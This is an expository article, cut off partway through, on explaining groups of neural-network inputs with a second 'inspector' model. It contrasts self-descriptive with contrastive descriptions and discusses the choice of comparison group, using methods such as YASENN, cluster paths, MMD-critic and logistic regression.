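# Explaining groups of inputs with a second model: self-descriptive and contrastive descriptions, and the choice of comparison group

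## What it means to describe a group of inputs with a second model

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained machine-learning model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Much of their work concerns neural networks, programs that pass an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers, called activations, seldom mean anything to a reader on their own. For example, a network computes thousands or millions of them to label a film review "positive".

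One family of methods describes groups of inputs in two stages. The first stage sorts the inputs into groups. It may use labels that people have supplied, a clustering algorithm (which puts similar items together), or the network's internal activity, so that reviews that produce similar activity go in the same group. This stage produces only lists of each group's members, such as 1,200 reviews in one group and 300 in another. In the second stage, another procedure, usually a model far simpler than the network, produces a readable description of a group from its members, such as a list of typical words, a short rule or a sentence.

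*YASENN* (Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2018) calls the second-stage procedure the inspector. The system, "Yet Another System Explaining Neural Networks", groups inputs by the sequence of activations they produce from layer to layer. Any method can serve as the inspector if it gives a readable description of the inputs in a group. The paper mentions logistic regression, decision trees and rule mining, as well as simpler methods such as averaging the members' features or choosing one member to represent the group.

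Zharov and colleagues argue that a second model, the inspector, can explain a grouping that came from inside a network without access to the network's internals. They treat the network as deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. If two inputs end up in different groups, the reason must lie in some difference between the inputs, and the inspector searches for that difference.

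The argument guarantees that a difference exists, but the inspector may not find the one the network used. Suppose a network groups reviews by sentence structure, and people who write such sentences also tend to use the word "masterpiece". An inspector that receives only word counts will report "masterpiece". Zharov and colleagues count it as an advantage that the inspector can use different features from the network, such as segments of an image instead of raw pixels, or a few summary figures instead of many table columns. Such features make descriptions shorter and clearer, but they also increase the risk of finding the wrong difference, because the network may never have used anything like them.

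### Why describe a group

Most explanation methods are either local or global. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the network classified a particular review as positive. It is specific, but each input has its own explanation, and nobody can read them all. A global explanation describes the whole model briefly, but it averages over inputs that the model may treat quite differently.

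*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented set of patients to show how an average can hide differences between groups. A model predicts whether a patient has a disease from the patient's age and the share of family members who have the disease. The smaller the change in a feature needed to flip a patient's prediction, the more important that feature is for that patient. Averaged over all patients, age is more important than family history. But when the patients are split into three groups, both features matter for young patients with a lot of the disease in the family, only age matters for young or middle-aged patients with little of it in the family, and neither matters much for older patients.

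The number of groups determines how local or global the explanation is. It is global when a single group holds the whole dataset and local when each input has its own group. Meng and colleagues give a further reason to choose a number in between. Scores for single inputs can shift a good deal when the input or the model changes slightly, and averaging over similar inputs removes some of that noise. Zharov and colleagues also place their explanations "somewhere between the local and the global scopes", but they explain something different. The scores in the patient example show which features drive the model's predictions within a group, whereas an inspector, in the YASENN sense, describes what the group's members are like. Some person or procedure has to supply such a description, for example "young patients with a lot of the disease in the family", before the scores are of any use.

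Meng and colleagues also argue that one cannot fix the groups first and explain them afterwards, because each step depends on the other. A good group is one whose members share an explanation, and the explanation changes when the membership does. Their algorithm therefore alternates between recomputing the scores inside each group and redrawing the groups, until the result stops improving. This seems right for their purpose, but the objection has less force where the groups come from the network's internal activity, since such a group is a fact about the network whether or not anyone can describe it. If the analyst redraws it until it has a neat description, the description will fit better, but the group will no longer be the one that came from the network. An inspector that leaves the groups unchanged will sometimes find no simple description, which is also informative.

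### A group by itself and a group by contrast

Zharov and colleagues classify inspectors by the inputs they use. A self-descriptive inspector describes a group without contrasting it with any other inputs. Their example is averaging, which computes the share of reviews in the group that contain each word and lists the most common words. A contrastive inspector separates the group from another set of inputs. Their example is logistic regression, a simple classifier that estimates how likely an input is to belong to the group by adding up its weighted features. The weights serve as the description.

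The other set of inputs is the comparison group. When the inspector is a classifier, the comparison group is its negative class, the examples it learns to reject. The analyst could, for example, pool all the remaining inputs (a one-vs-rest comparison), use a single neighbouring group, or use inputs that the network labelled differently.

A self-descriptive description is a function of the group alone, *d*(*G*), while a contrastive description is a function of the group and the comparison group, *d*(*G*, *H*). Replacing *H* can change the contrastive description completely, even if *G* stays the same. A contrastive description is therefore incomplete without its comparison group, much as "forty kilometres away" is incomplete without a starting point.

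Self-descriptive and contrastive descriptions can take the same form. A list of words can come from averaging, which makes it self-descriptive, or from a classifier, which makes it contrastive. A language model's sentence about a group is self-descriptive if the prompt contains only members of the group, and contrastive if the prompt also contains inputs from outside the group and asks for the difference.

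Zharov and colleagues call the choice of comparison group "reminiscent" of the choice of baseline in gradient attribution, but they give the likeness only one sentence. Gradient attribution scores each feature of an input by its contribution to the output, and may measure that contribution from a reference input, the baseline. In both cases the analyst has to choose what to compare with, and the result depends on that choice. It is less clear how far the likeness goes, since a baseline is typically one input rather than a set of them. An attribution also concerns the network's output, whereas an inspector's description concerns which inputs belong to a group.

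### Earlier forms of the distinction

*YASENN* introduced new terms for an existing distinction. In information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents, the two approaches are called cluster-internal and differential labelling. A cluster-internal method labels a cluster of documents using only that cluster, for example with its most heavily weighted words or the title of its most central document. A differential method picks words that are distributed differently inside the cluster and outside it. Both have well-known weaknesses. In a cluster of news stories about oil, an internal method may pick "year" or "Tuesday", which are common there only because they are common everywhere, and a differential method may pick a word so rare that hardly any of the stories contain it.

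In machine learning, Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, defined two kinds of description. A characteristic description gives the properties that members of a class share, while a discriminant description gives only what distinguishes the class from others. Michalski and Kaufman (1997), in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, later applied both to 24 computer hard drives, in what amounts to an early two-stage analysis. A clustering program sorted the drives into three classes. The characteristic rule for one class had five conditions: the maker offers toll-free support, the drive meets a certain radio-interference standard, it has no encryption, and its connector and guarantee take certain values. The discriminant rule for the same class had only one condition, toll-free support. A five-year warranty was then enough to tell the other two classes apart.

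Both sets of rules sort all 24 drives identically, so accuracy on the data gives no reason to prefer either. But someone who has only the discriminant rule does not learn that drives in the class lack encryption. The discriminant rules also cover many more combinations of features that are absent from the data, as Michalski and Kaufman show by plotting the combinations each set covers. A drive unlike any of the 24 would still fall into the class if its maker offered toll-free support. This is harmless if the only task is to tell these three classes apart, but misleading if someone takes the rule as a description of what drives in the class are like.

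The hard drive example makes describing a group look easier than it is, because the clustering program searched for classes with simple descriptions. Groups that come from a neural network may not have simple descriptions.

By the early 1980s, several philosophers of science had argued that the question "Why P?" is often short for "Why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is an alternative the person asking has in mind. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. Every event has many causes, though, and a foil helps to pick out the ones worth mentioning. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why the famine struck India rather than another country that had the same drought. To explain that,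 one may have to cite another real cause of the same famine, the government's failure to store enough food.

Another of Lipton's cases is closer to comparing groups, because both outcomes in the contrast actually happened. Smith contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains this difference if Jones did not have untreated syphilis too. If he did, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted it. Lipton concludes that explaining a contrast requires a cause on one side with no counterpart on the other. He likens this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases alike in every relevant respect but one.

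Lipton's account calls for a cause that makes the difference, but the difference an inspector reports may not have caused anything the network did. Mill's method addresses this by comparing two cases that match in every other respect, but two groups of real inputs usually differ in dozens of ways at once. Lipton admits that multiple differences are a problem for the account and leaves it open. In practice, it therefore matters how closely the comparison group resembles the group under study, since a close match leaves fewer differences that the inspector could report.

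In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) apply the idea of a foil to neural networks. They illustrate it with a hiring decision. An explanation of why a company hired someone rather than not hiring them leaves out the fact that the person applied, because they would have applied in either case. An explanation of why the company hired this person rather than another candidate also leaves out a university degree that both of them hold. Their method keeps the input fixed and contrasts two labels that the network could have given it, such as "dentist" and "surgeon" for one short biography, whereas a contrastive inspector contrasts two sets of inputs. In both settings, the explanation leaves out whatever the two sides share.

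People seldom state the foil, so listeners usually have to infer it from context, as Besch and Gerstenberg note in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*. Jacovi and colleagues warn that readers may assume a different foil from the one behind the explanation. This problem also affects self-descriptive descriptions, even though computing them involves no comparison. A reader who learns that nine in ten members of a group contain a certain word will probably assume the word is distinctive of the group, and so compare the group with an imagined background that nobody has checked.

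### An example with three groups of reviews

An invented example illustrates the choices. A network classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Group A is one kind of review that it classifies as positive, group B is all the other reviews that it classifies as positive, and group C is the reviews that it classifies as negative. Groups B and C are the same size. The split within the positive reviews is plausible, since Zharov and colleagues found two distinct kinds of positive review in a similar network. The table gives the share of reviews in each group that contain each of three words.

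| Word | A: one kind of positive review | B: other positive reviews | C: negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "great" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "bad" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

A self-descriptive description of group A uses only the first column of numbers. A contrastive description also needs the column for B, the column for C, or the two pooled. B and C are equal in size, so each counts for half of the pool. The table lists each word separately and doesn't show how often two words appear in the same review, so any inspector that weighs several words together needs a further assumption about that.

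## How a network's internal activity is turned into groups

An inspector can only explain the groups it receives. Suppose the first stage in the example with three groups of reviews had merged A and B because the network labels both positive. The word "great" would then appear in between 30% and 80% of the merged group's reviews. An inspector would report that share correctly, but it would not be accurate for either A or B alone.

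*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) found that a good score for the explanation does not rule this problem out. Rai and colleagues searched for circuits, which are small subsets of a language model's components and connections that can do a task without the rest. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component disabled. The circuit for adding numbers scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a second task, recalling which object is in which box. The circuit for the second task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two differently. Yet when the tasks were mixed half and half, the search returned a single circuit, and its scores of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes do not show that the examples belong in two groups.

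### From activations to codes

YASENN groups inputs by their sequences of activations. Zharov and colleagues call each sequence a stream and count the input itself as its first element. Streams are hard to group directly because they are long lists of continuous numbers with no natural measure of distance between streams. YASENN therefore uses regression trees to compress each stream into a short code.

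A regression tree predicts a number using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain activation exceeds 0.4. The answers lead each input to one of the tree's end points, or leaves. The prediction at a leaf is the average target value of the training inputs that reached it. The fitting procedure picks questions that keep the squared errors small.

YASENN fits one small tree per layer, leaving out the last, and the trees jointly imitate the network's output. The starting prediction *F*₀ is the same for every input, namely the network's average output over the data. The first tree takes the input features and predicts what is missing, the network's output minus *F*₀. Adding its prediction gives *F*₁. The next tree takes the activations of the next layer and predicts what is still missing, and so on:

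*F*ₗ₊₁(*x*) = *F*ₗ(*x*) + *T*ₗ(*a*ₗ(*x*)), with *T*ₗ fitted to *NN*(*x*) − *F*ₗ(*x*)

Here *a*ₗ(*x*) stands for the activations of layer *l* on input *x*, *T*ₗ for that layer's tree, and *NN*(*x*) for the network's output. This is gradient boosting, a standard technique in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, except that each tree here uses the activations of a different layer. An input's code is the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. Inputs with the same code form a group.

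In a small invented example, a network has two hidden layers and one output, a score that averages 0 and is high for positive reviews. Three trees, each with two leaves, imitate the network.

| Tree | Takes as input | Adds at leaf 1 | Adds at leaf 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | word counts | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Second | first hidden layer | −1 | +1 |
| Third | second hidden layer | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Suppose the network gives a review a score of 3.4, and the review reaches leaf 2 in every tree. The first tree accounts for 0.5 of the score and leaves 2.9, the second leaves 1.9, and the third leaves 0.4. The review's code is 2-2-2, and its imitated score is 3, the sum of the three trees' values. With two leaves per tree, there are at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 codes, and some may have no members. Codes 2-2-1 and 1-1-2 both add up to 0, but reviews with these codes belong to different groups because the grouping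 reflects intermediate activity as well as the result.

Zharov and colleagues considered two simpler designs. A single tree given all the activations would probably use only the last layers, because they are closest to the output, and the code would leave out the earlier ones. Separate trees, each imitating the whole output from its own layer, might all learn much the same thing. Linking the trees makes each one add something the earlier trees did not capture, which matters when there are only a few trees.

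The trees also approximate the network's raw outputs (logits) rather than its probabilities. A typical classifier computes one logit per class and converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. This conversion loses information, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also uses exponentials, which the authors argue would take many deep trees to approximate. But the lost information has no effect on the network's prediction. Logits of (2, 0) and (5, 3) give identical probabilities, yet trees fitted to logits may put the two inputs in different groups, and an inspector would then be explaining a difference irrelevant to the prediction.

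Zharov and colleagues would rather explain most decisions very well than all of them moderately well, so they recommend two filters before any inspector starts work. The first removes inputs whose output the trees imitate badly, because their codes are poor evidence of what the network did. The researchers prefer to measure this error on the probabilities, even though the trees imitate logits. The second removes codes shared by few inputs, which give an inspector too little to learn from.

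### Four clouds of points

Zharov and colleagues demonstrate the compression on data with two features, so that they can plot the groups. They sampled 7,500 points from four Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds, assigned the left clouds to one class and the right clouds to the other, and flipped the class of 2% of the points at random. They then trained a small network with two units per layer. The trees for the first three layers had two leaves each, and those for the next two had four each, which allows up to 128 codes.

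The trees divided the plane most finely along the network's decision boundary, where its output changes fastest. Some groups consisted of several disconnected regions. This can happen because a leaf covers a single block of activations, and distant inputs can produce activations in the same block. For example, if a hidden unit is active both far to the left and far to the right, one question about that unit puts both ends of the plane in the same leaf. Such a group may reflect a real similarity in the network's activations, but it is awkward to describe because the average of its members may lie in the gap between the regions, where the group has no members.

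The demonstration also shows a drawback of the filters. The trees imitated the network worst in the sparse centre and in the bottom-left corner, where there were few points and the network had learned a strangely shaped boundary. Filtering out the worst-imitated 5% of the training points therefore removes much of what a person checking the network would want to know about. Zharov and colleagues suggest generating new inputs in the poorly imitated area and fitting the trees again there. This is easy with two features, but much harder with film reviews, where new inputs would have to be realistic text.

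### Other sources of groups

*TreeView*, by Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues (2016), first clusters a layer's neurons into "factors", sets of neurons whose activations have a similar distribution across the training data. It then clusters the inputs separately within each factor, so that each input has one cluster number per factor. A decision tree predicts the class from these numbers. For each factor, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) predicts the cluster number from the input's own features and ranks the features that matter. In a test on 2,310 small image regions from seven outdoor categories, the first factor ruled out grass, path, sky and window for one region, and ruling out cement took three more factors. The reported accuracies are 96% and 94%, apparently for the network and the tree that stands in for it. These similar scores are limited evidence that the tree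 matches the network, because two classifiers with those accuracies could still disagree on as many as one input in ten.

A more direct approach is to cluster the inputs at each layer and record the sequence of clusters that each input passes through. *PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) did this for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Four paths covered 97% of the zeros, and the average images along them showed four ways of writing a zero. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) developed the idea further and measured how well it works. It uses k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the activations and assigns each input to the nearest. Unlike YASENN's trees, k-means needs a measure of distance between activations and ignores the network's output, so it may separate inputs by differences that don't affect the prediction.

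Kroeger and Bindschaedler first tested paths on a network with a known fault. They pasted a red patch on most training images of cats and a blue patch on most images of dogs. The network learned the patches instead of the animals, and its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when the patch colours were random. One path contained 4,578 images, all but two with a blue patch, and another contained 4,572, all but five with a red patch. This is good evidence that paths can expose a shortcut, although a shortcut this strong is easy to find.

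Their second test used a network that classifies hair colour in photographs. They trained a random forest to predict the network's answer from the path alone. With five clusters in the final layer, the forest matched the network on 71% of images using that layer only and on 81% using the whole path, so the earlier layers carry information that the final layer's clusters lose. Ten final clusters raised the figure to 88%, and fifteen raised it to about 90%, where it levelled off.

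The paths were also less stable than the answers. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler rotated, shifted and rescaled the photographs slightly, the network kept its answer for at least 90% of them under every combination, but the share of layers in which an image stayed in the same cluster fell as low as 77%. They interpret this as an early warning that the network's internal processing is drifting. Some images may instead have switched clusters because they were already near the edge of one, where a small change is enough to move them into another.

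Groups can also come from the explanations themselves. *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents GIME, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, not its activations. Each group has a linear formula that approximates the model for the group's members. It also has a region, defined by weights on the input features, that determines which inputs the formula applies to. GIME starts from k-means groups, then alternates between adjusting the regions and refitting the formulas, much as the algorithm of Meng and colleagues does. For a model that predicts cars' fuel consumption, it found four groups: American cars with many cylinders, American cars with few, Japanese cars with small engines, and European cars with low acceleration figures. The region also describes the group, so GIME doesn't need a separate inspector.

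Gao and colleagues also tested how much it matters how the groups are formed, keeping the number of groups and the type of formula fixed. On the car data, the formulas' typical error on new inputs was 0.127 for GIME, 0.157 when they clustered the cars and then explained each cluster, and 0.368 when they explained each car and then clustered the explanations. On film reviews, clustering the explanations worked better than clustering the inputs, but GIME had the smallest error. On a set of news articles, adding groups improved the fit up to about 15 groups and then slowly worsened it. In a user study with only five participants, people correctly predicted the model's output for 84% of film reviews with GIME and 76% with the best rival method. With five reviews each, that is a difference of two answers.

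Recent methods use different criteria to choose regions. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) splits the inputs repeatedly until different methods of scoring features agree within each region. In one of its examples, a feature raises the output when a second feature is 1 and lowers it when the second is −1. The first feature's average effect is zero, which hides its importance, but splitting on the second feature reveals it. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a region whose members nearly always produce a certain kind of output while inputs outside it almost never do. Its score multiplies these two success rates, so a region must do well on both to score well. All these regions show how a model's output behaves, but they don't show which inputs its layers treat alike.

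Researchers have begun to group language model prompts by the circuits that produce the answers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each of many sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the small model GPT-2, the circuits fell into two clusters according to the order of the names. In Pythia, another small model, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording of the sentence. Grouping the sentences by their text alone would have produced the same groups for both models.

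### How far the groups depend on the settings

The number of possible codes is the product of the number of leaves in each tree, so every added layer multiplies it. Ten trees with four leaves each allow more than a million codes. Most codes usually match no inputs, but the rest can still be too many to read. Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied their paths to a large image classifier and used only four of its layers, with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters. Of the 800,000 possible paths, 28,712 occurred, and the thousand most common covered only 47% of the images. Zharov and colleagues list this growth as a limitation of their method. For film reviews, they limited it by using trees so small that only 16 codes were possible.

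They also say they have no good way to choose the size of the trees. Larger trees imitate the network better but produce more groups, and the researchers did not look for the best compromise. The number of groups is thus largely the analyst's decision, so finding 16 codes does not mean that the network has 16 ways of processing a review.

Even with fixed settings, slightly different data may produce different groups. YASENN's procedure is deterministic, but this only guarantees the same trees for the same data. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that a small change in the data can alter a question near the top of a tree and therefore everything below it. The structure of a tree that imitates a model may then depend more on the sample than on the model. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) repeatedly resampled tables of data or added noise to them,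 and found that popular interpretation methods, including clustering, were often unstable.

The groups come from trees that imitate the network. If two inputs get different codes, some difference between the inputs must explain it, but this is true of any deterministic procedure, including trees that imitate the network badly. An inspector can therefore accurately describe a division that the trees introduced and the network never made.

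For this reason, Rai and colleagues treat their clusters as hypotheses and compare them with random divisions of the same examples. They clustered examples by how much each connection in the model contributed to the answer, and checked whether the circuits from different clusters worked on different versions of a task. The clusters showed a clear separation in four of the seven cases with the strongest evidence of two mechanisms, and random groups did so in two. In the other 129 cases, where the evidence was weaker or absent, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

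## Describing a group on its own: averages and typical examples

The simplest inspector averages each feature over the members of a group. If the group has *n* members and *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of feature *j* for member *i*, the average is

*m*ⱼ = (*x*₁ⱼ + *x*₂ⱼ + … + *x*ₙⱼ) / *n*

Together, the averages make up the group's centroid, its central point. For a yes-or-no feature, the average is the share of members that have it, as in the table of film reviews. For images of equal size, the features are the brightness values of the pixels, so the averages form a picture. Zharov and colleagues averaged the images in three groups that their network classified as the digit 7, each with at least a hundred images. The three pictures showed different ways of writing a 7.

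A reader can take in an average image at a glance, but not the averages of the roughly 6,000 words that Zharov and colleagues used for film reviews. The usual solution is to sort the words by average and report the top few. In the example with three groups of reviews, "film" ranks first for group A, at 0.9, although it is equally common in B and C. "Great" ranks second, at 0.8. The order is the same for group B, even though "great" averages only 0.3 there, so a reader who sees only the rankings cannot tell the two kinds of positive review apart.

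A list of common words also leaves out what a group lacks. Only 5% of the reviews in A contain "bad", which is informative, but with a real vocabulary the list would be too short to include that word. Listing the rarest words instead would not help, because any group lacks most words. An absence is notable only if the word is more common elsewhere. Koopman and Wang (2017), in *Mutual Information based labelling and comparing clusters*, therefore take the other groups into account when they label clusters of astronomy articles. If a cluster holds 10% of the articles, they expect it to have 10% of a word's occurrences, and they make the score negative for any word that occurs less often than expected.

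### Three ways to label news stories

A textbook example uses k-means to cluster 10,000 Reuters news stories and labels each cluster in three ways. The first label is the ten words with the highest weights in the cluster's centroid. The second is the ten words with the highest mutual information, a contrastive measure of how much knowing whether a story contains a word helps in guessing whether the story is in the cluster. The third is the title of the story nearest the centroid. The two word lists share six to eight of their ten words, so the table gives only the words that appear in one list but not the other.

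| Stories in cluster | Only in the centroid list | Only in the mutual-information list | Title nearest the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 622 | power, 000, refinery, gas | barrels, dolly, capacity, petroleum | Hurricane Dolly heads for Mexico coast |
| 1,017 | russian, grozny, court | troops, forces, rebels | Russia's Lebed meets rebel chief in Chechnya |
| 1,259 | cents, september | delivery, desk | Export Business – Grain/oilseeds complex |

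The shared words "oil" and "crude" show that the first cluster is about oil, but its title is about Hurricane Dolly. Stories about the hurricane are in this cluster because it affected oil prices, and one of them happened to lie nearest the centre. For the second cluster, the title is more informative than the mutual-information words. Those words could describe almost any armed conflict, but the title shows that many of the stories concern Chechnya. The centroid words include "Grozny", which also points to Chechnya if readers know that it is the Chechen capital.

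The centroid lists contain slightly more useless words, such as "000" and "september", but the mutual-information lists have some too, such as "desk" and "forces". The contrastive method has only a small advantage here, perhaps because the clusters cover very different subjects, so words common in one are mostly uncommon in the others. Groups A and B of the film reviews are much more alike, so shared words would take up more of their lists.

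### Groups that an average misrepresents

Suppose a group contains 60 reviews of 90 to 110 words, averaging 100, and 40 reviews of 590 to 610 words, averaging 600. The average length for the whole group is 300 words, and no review is close to that length. Picking the member nearest the average gives a real review, but it will have 110 words, which is unusually long even among the short reviews.

Average images have the same problem. When Zharov and colleagues grouped digits that their network had misclassified, one group contained images that each looked like both a 4 and a 9. An average that looks like both could also come from a mixture of clear 4s and clear 9s, so the average alone doesn't show which kind of images the group contains. Individual images are more informative. The network gave one image a 0.44 probability of being a 9 and a 0.42 probability of being a 4, so that image is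 ambiguous. It gave another image, which was actually a 9, a 0.98 probability of being a 4.

Averages also don't show how features vary together. Suppose "funny" and "sad" each appear in half of a group's reviews, so both averages are 0.5. Half the reviews might contain both words and the rest neither, as could happen if half the films are bittersweet comedies. Or every review might contain exactly one of the words, because the group mixes comedies with tragedies. An analyst could report how often each pair of words occurs together, but 6,000 words form about 18 million pairs.

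### Prototypes and criticisms

A real member of a group has a combination of features that actually occurs, and several members can represent a mixed group better than one. Researchers call such representative members prototypes. According to the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), one way to find them is to use a clustering method such as k-medoids, whose cluster centres are always points from the data.

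Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that prototypes alone give too simple a picture, because people tend to over-generalise from typical cases. Their method, MMD-critic, adds "criticisms", members that the prototypes represent badly. It needs a measure of similarity between two inputs, typically one that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides explaining the paper, splits the score for a set of prototypes into relevancy and redundancy:

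score = 2 × (average similarity between members and prototypes) − (average similarity among the prototypes)

The second average includes each prototype's similarity to itself. The first term raises the score when prototypes resemble many members, and the second lowers it when prototypes resemble one another. The method adds prototypes one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. Under certain conditions on the similarity measure, the resulting score is at least 63% of the best possible score.

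To find criticisms, MMD-critic takes each input's average similarity to the whole group and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive difference means that similar inputs are more common in the group than among the prototypes, and a large negative difference means that they are less common. The method picks inputs with a large difference in either direction.

Suppose a group of 100 reviews contains 45 short verdicts, 35 long essays and 20 plot summaries, and two reviews have similarity 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The best pair of prototypes is a verdict and an essay, which scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.15 for a verdict and a summary and −0.1 for two verdicts. The gap is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 for verdicts, 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15 for essays and 0.20 − 0 = 0.20 for plot summaries. Plot summaries have the largest gap, so the first criticism is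 a plot summary. A single review unlike all the others would have a gap of only 0.01. MMD-critic therefore mainly selects criticisms from sizeable minorities, although a further term that rewards variety among the criticisms may still bring in a single unusual review.

The gaps for verdicts and essays arise because the two prototypes count equally, although the group has more verdicts than essays. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) introduced ProtoDash, which gives each prototype a weight that shows how much of the group it represents.

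On photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms that MMD-critic found included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. These are easy to understand, but it is less clear how much they help people. Kim and colleagues tested this with four participants, who assigned new animal photographs to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with the same number of images but only prototypes, 55% with randomly chosen images, and 56% with all the images, which also took them longest. With so few people, the difference between 87.5% and 75% may be chance. One of the paper's reviewers for the NIPS 2016 conference also pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well.

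A later test with crowd workers was less encouraging. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) used a similar task, again with six groups, and people who saw MMD-critic's examples were right 50.6% of the time. A much simpler method, which took the images a network was most and least confident about, reached 49.4%. The best method reached 57.1%. Its prototypes were images that the network still classified correctly after ten steps of an attack designed to cause mistakes, and its criticisms were images that the network misclassified after one step. Choosing good prototypes may matter more than adding criticisms, because this method still reached 55.0% without its criticisms, and the difference of about two points is smaller than the reported standard deviation of about three.

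### The comparison hidden in a list of averages

An average depends only on the group, but the choice of which averages to report usually also depends on something outside it. In the Reuters example, no centroid list contains "the" or "and", though both must be among the most frequent words in every cluster. An earlier step must have removed them or reduced their weight because they are common in general. Before training their network, Zharov and colleagues also deleted words that occurred more than 10,000 times in their film reviews, which probably removed "film".

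The comparison is easier to see when an analyst standardises the averages, a common way to put features with different units on one scale:

*z*ⱼ = (*m*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ) / *σ*ⱼ

Here *μ*ⱼ is the feature's mean in the whole population and *σ*ⱼ its standard deviation there. If the three groups of reviews are equally large and together form the population, the scores for group A are 0 for "film", 0.74 for "great" and −0.43 for "bad". "Film" has gone from first place to no importance, and the negative score for "bad" shows that the word is rarer in A than in the population. If the population consists only of the positive reviews, the score for "great" falls to 0.50 and the score for "bad" becomes 0, because "bad" is just as rare in B. The scores change even though group A does not. A table of such scores is therefore a contrastive description, although it may look like a profile of a single group. Its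 comparison group is the population, which here includes the group itself.

Topic models, which sort documents by subject, often contain a milder version of this comparison. *BERTopic* (2022) describes each cluster of documents by its highest-scoring words, where

score = (count in the cluster) × log(1 + *A* / count in all clusters)

and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose each group of reviews has 100 reviews of 100 words, and no review uses "film" or "great" twice. For group A, "great" then scores about 348 and "film" about 327. The discount is just large enough to reverse their order, and "film" still comes second. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to find keywords for clusters of published research. A reader who takes the keywords for the most common words in each cluster will be slightly wrong.

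*InfoClus* (Lai, Heiter and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison explicit. For each group, the method shows the distributions of the few features that differ most from the full dataset. In a small worked example, one of two features has a mean of 1.5 in a group of four points and 3.5 in all eight, and it varies far less within the group. The method reports that feature and omits the other, which differs less. The reported numbers describe only the group, but different data outside the group could have changed which features were chosen.

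A description relies on a hidden comparison if changing only the inputs outside the group would change the description. An average image doesn't rely on one, because it shows every pixel without selecting among them. Neither does a table with only a few columns, if it reports all of them. A plain ranking by share also avoids comparison, but it puts a common word like "film" first. With thousands of features, an analyst who wants a short and informative list can hardly avoid a comparison, and should therefore name the population used for it.

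### Uses for a description without contrast

When people need to recognise new members of a group, a description that only tells the known groups apart may wrongly include outsiders, as the one-condition rule for hard drives would. The word "film" doesn't help to separate group A from groups B and C, but it does help to separate A from hotel reviews, which may also contain "great" and lack "bad".

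Prototypes raise the same issue. *Interpretable Clustering* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features and three groups, whose prototypes lie at (1, 1), (4.5, 4.5) and (1, 5). A rule that always picks the nearest prototype would put a new input at (20, 20) in the second group, although it resembles none of that group's members. A rule that accepts only inputs within a certain distance of a prototype would reject it. *Are Economists Open to AI?* gets its keywords by comparing clusters, but it measures how close a forum post is to a research topic by comparing the post with the topic's centre, which is the average position of its papers.

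Describing a group on its own is also useful when the groups come from a network's activity, because changing the size of the trees may split or merge a group's neighbours without changing its own members. The average of its members remains correct, but a contrast with those neighbours would have to be recomputed.

In other cases there is no sensible comparison group. In a talk on MMD-critic, Kim and colleagues imagine someone who has just received a billion images and wants to know what they are like. The group is the entire dataset, so a comparison group would have to be chosen arbitrarily from some other collection. A set of prototypes and criticisms describes the dataset using only its own images.

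## Describing a group by contrast: logistic regression weights

The simplest contrastive inspector subtracts one group's averages from another's. For group A of the film reviews and the negative reviews in group C, the differences are 0 for "film", 0.6 for "great" and −0.55 for "bad". "Film" drops out, as it should. But subtraction treats each word separately, so it doesn't show how to combine the words to decide which group a review belongs to. Logistic regression does this by giving each feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ, adding up the weighted features and a constant *b*, and turning the sum into a probability:

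*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and P(member) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The sum *s* is the log-odds of membership, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the input is a member to the probability that it is not. A weight is therefore the change in the log-odds when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same.

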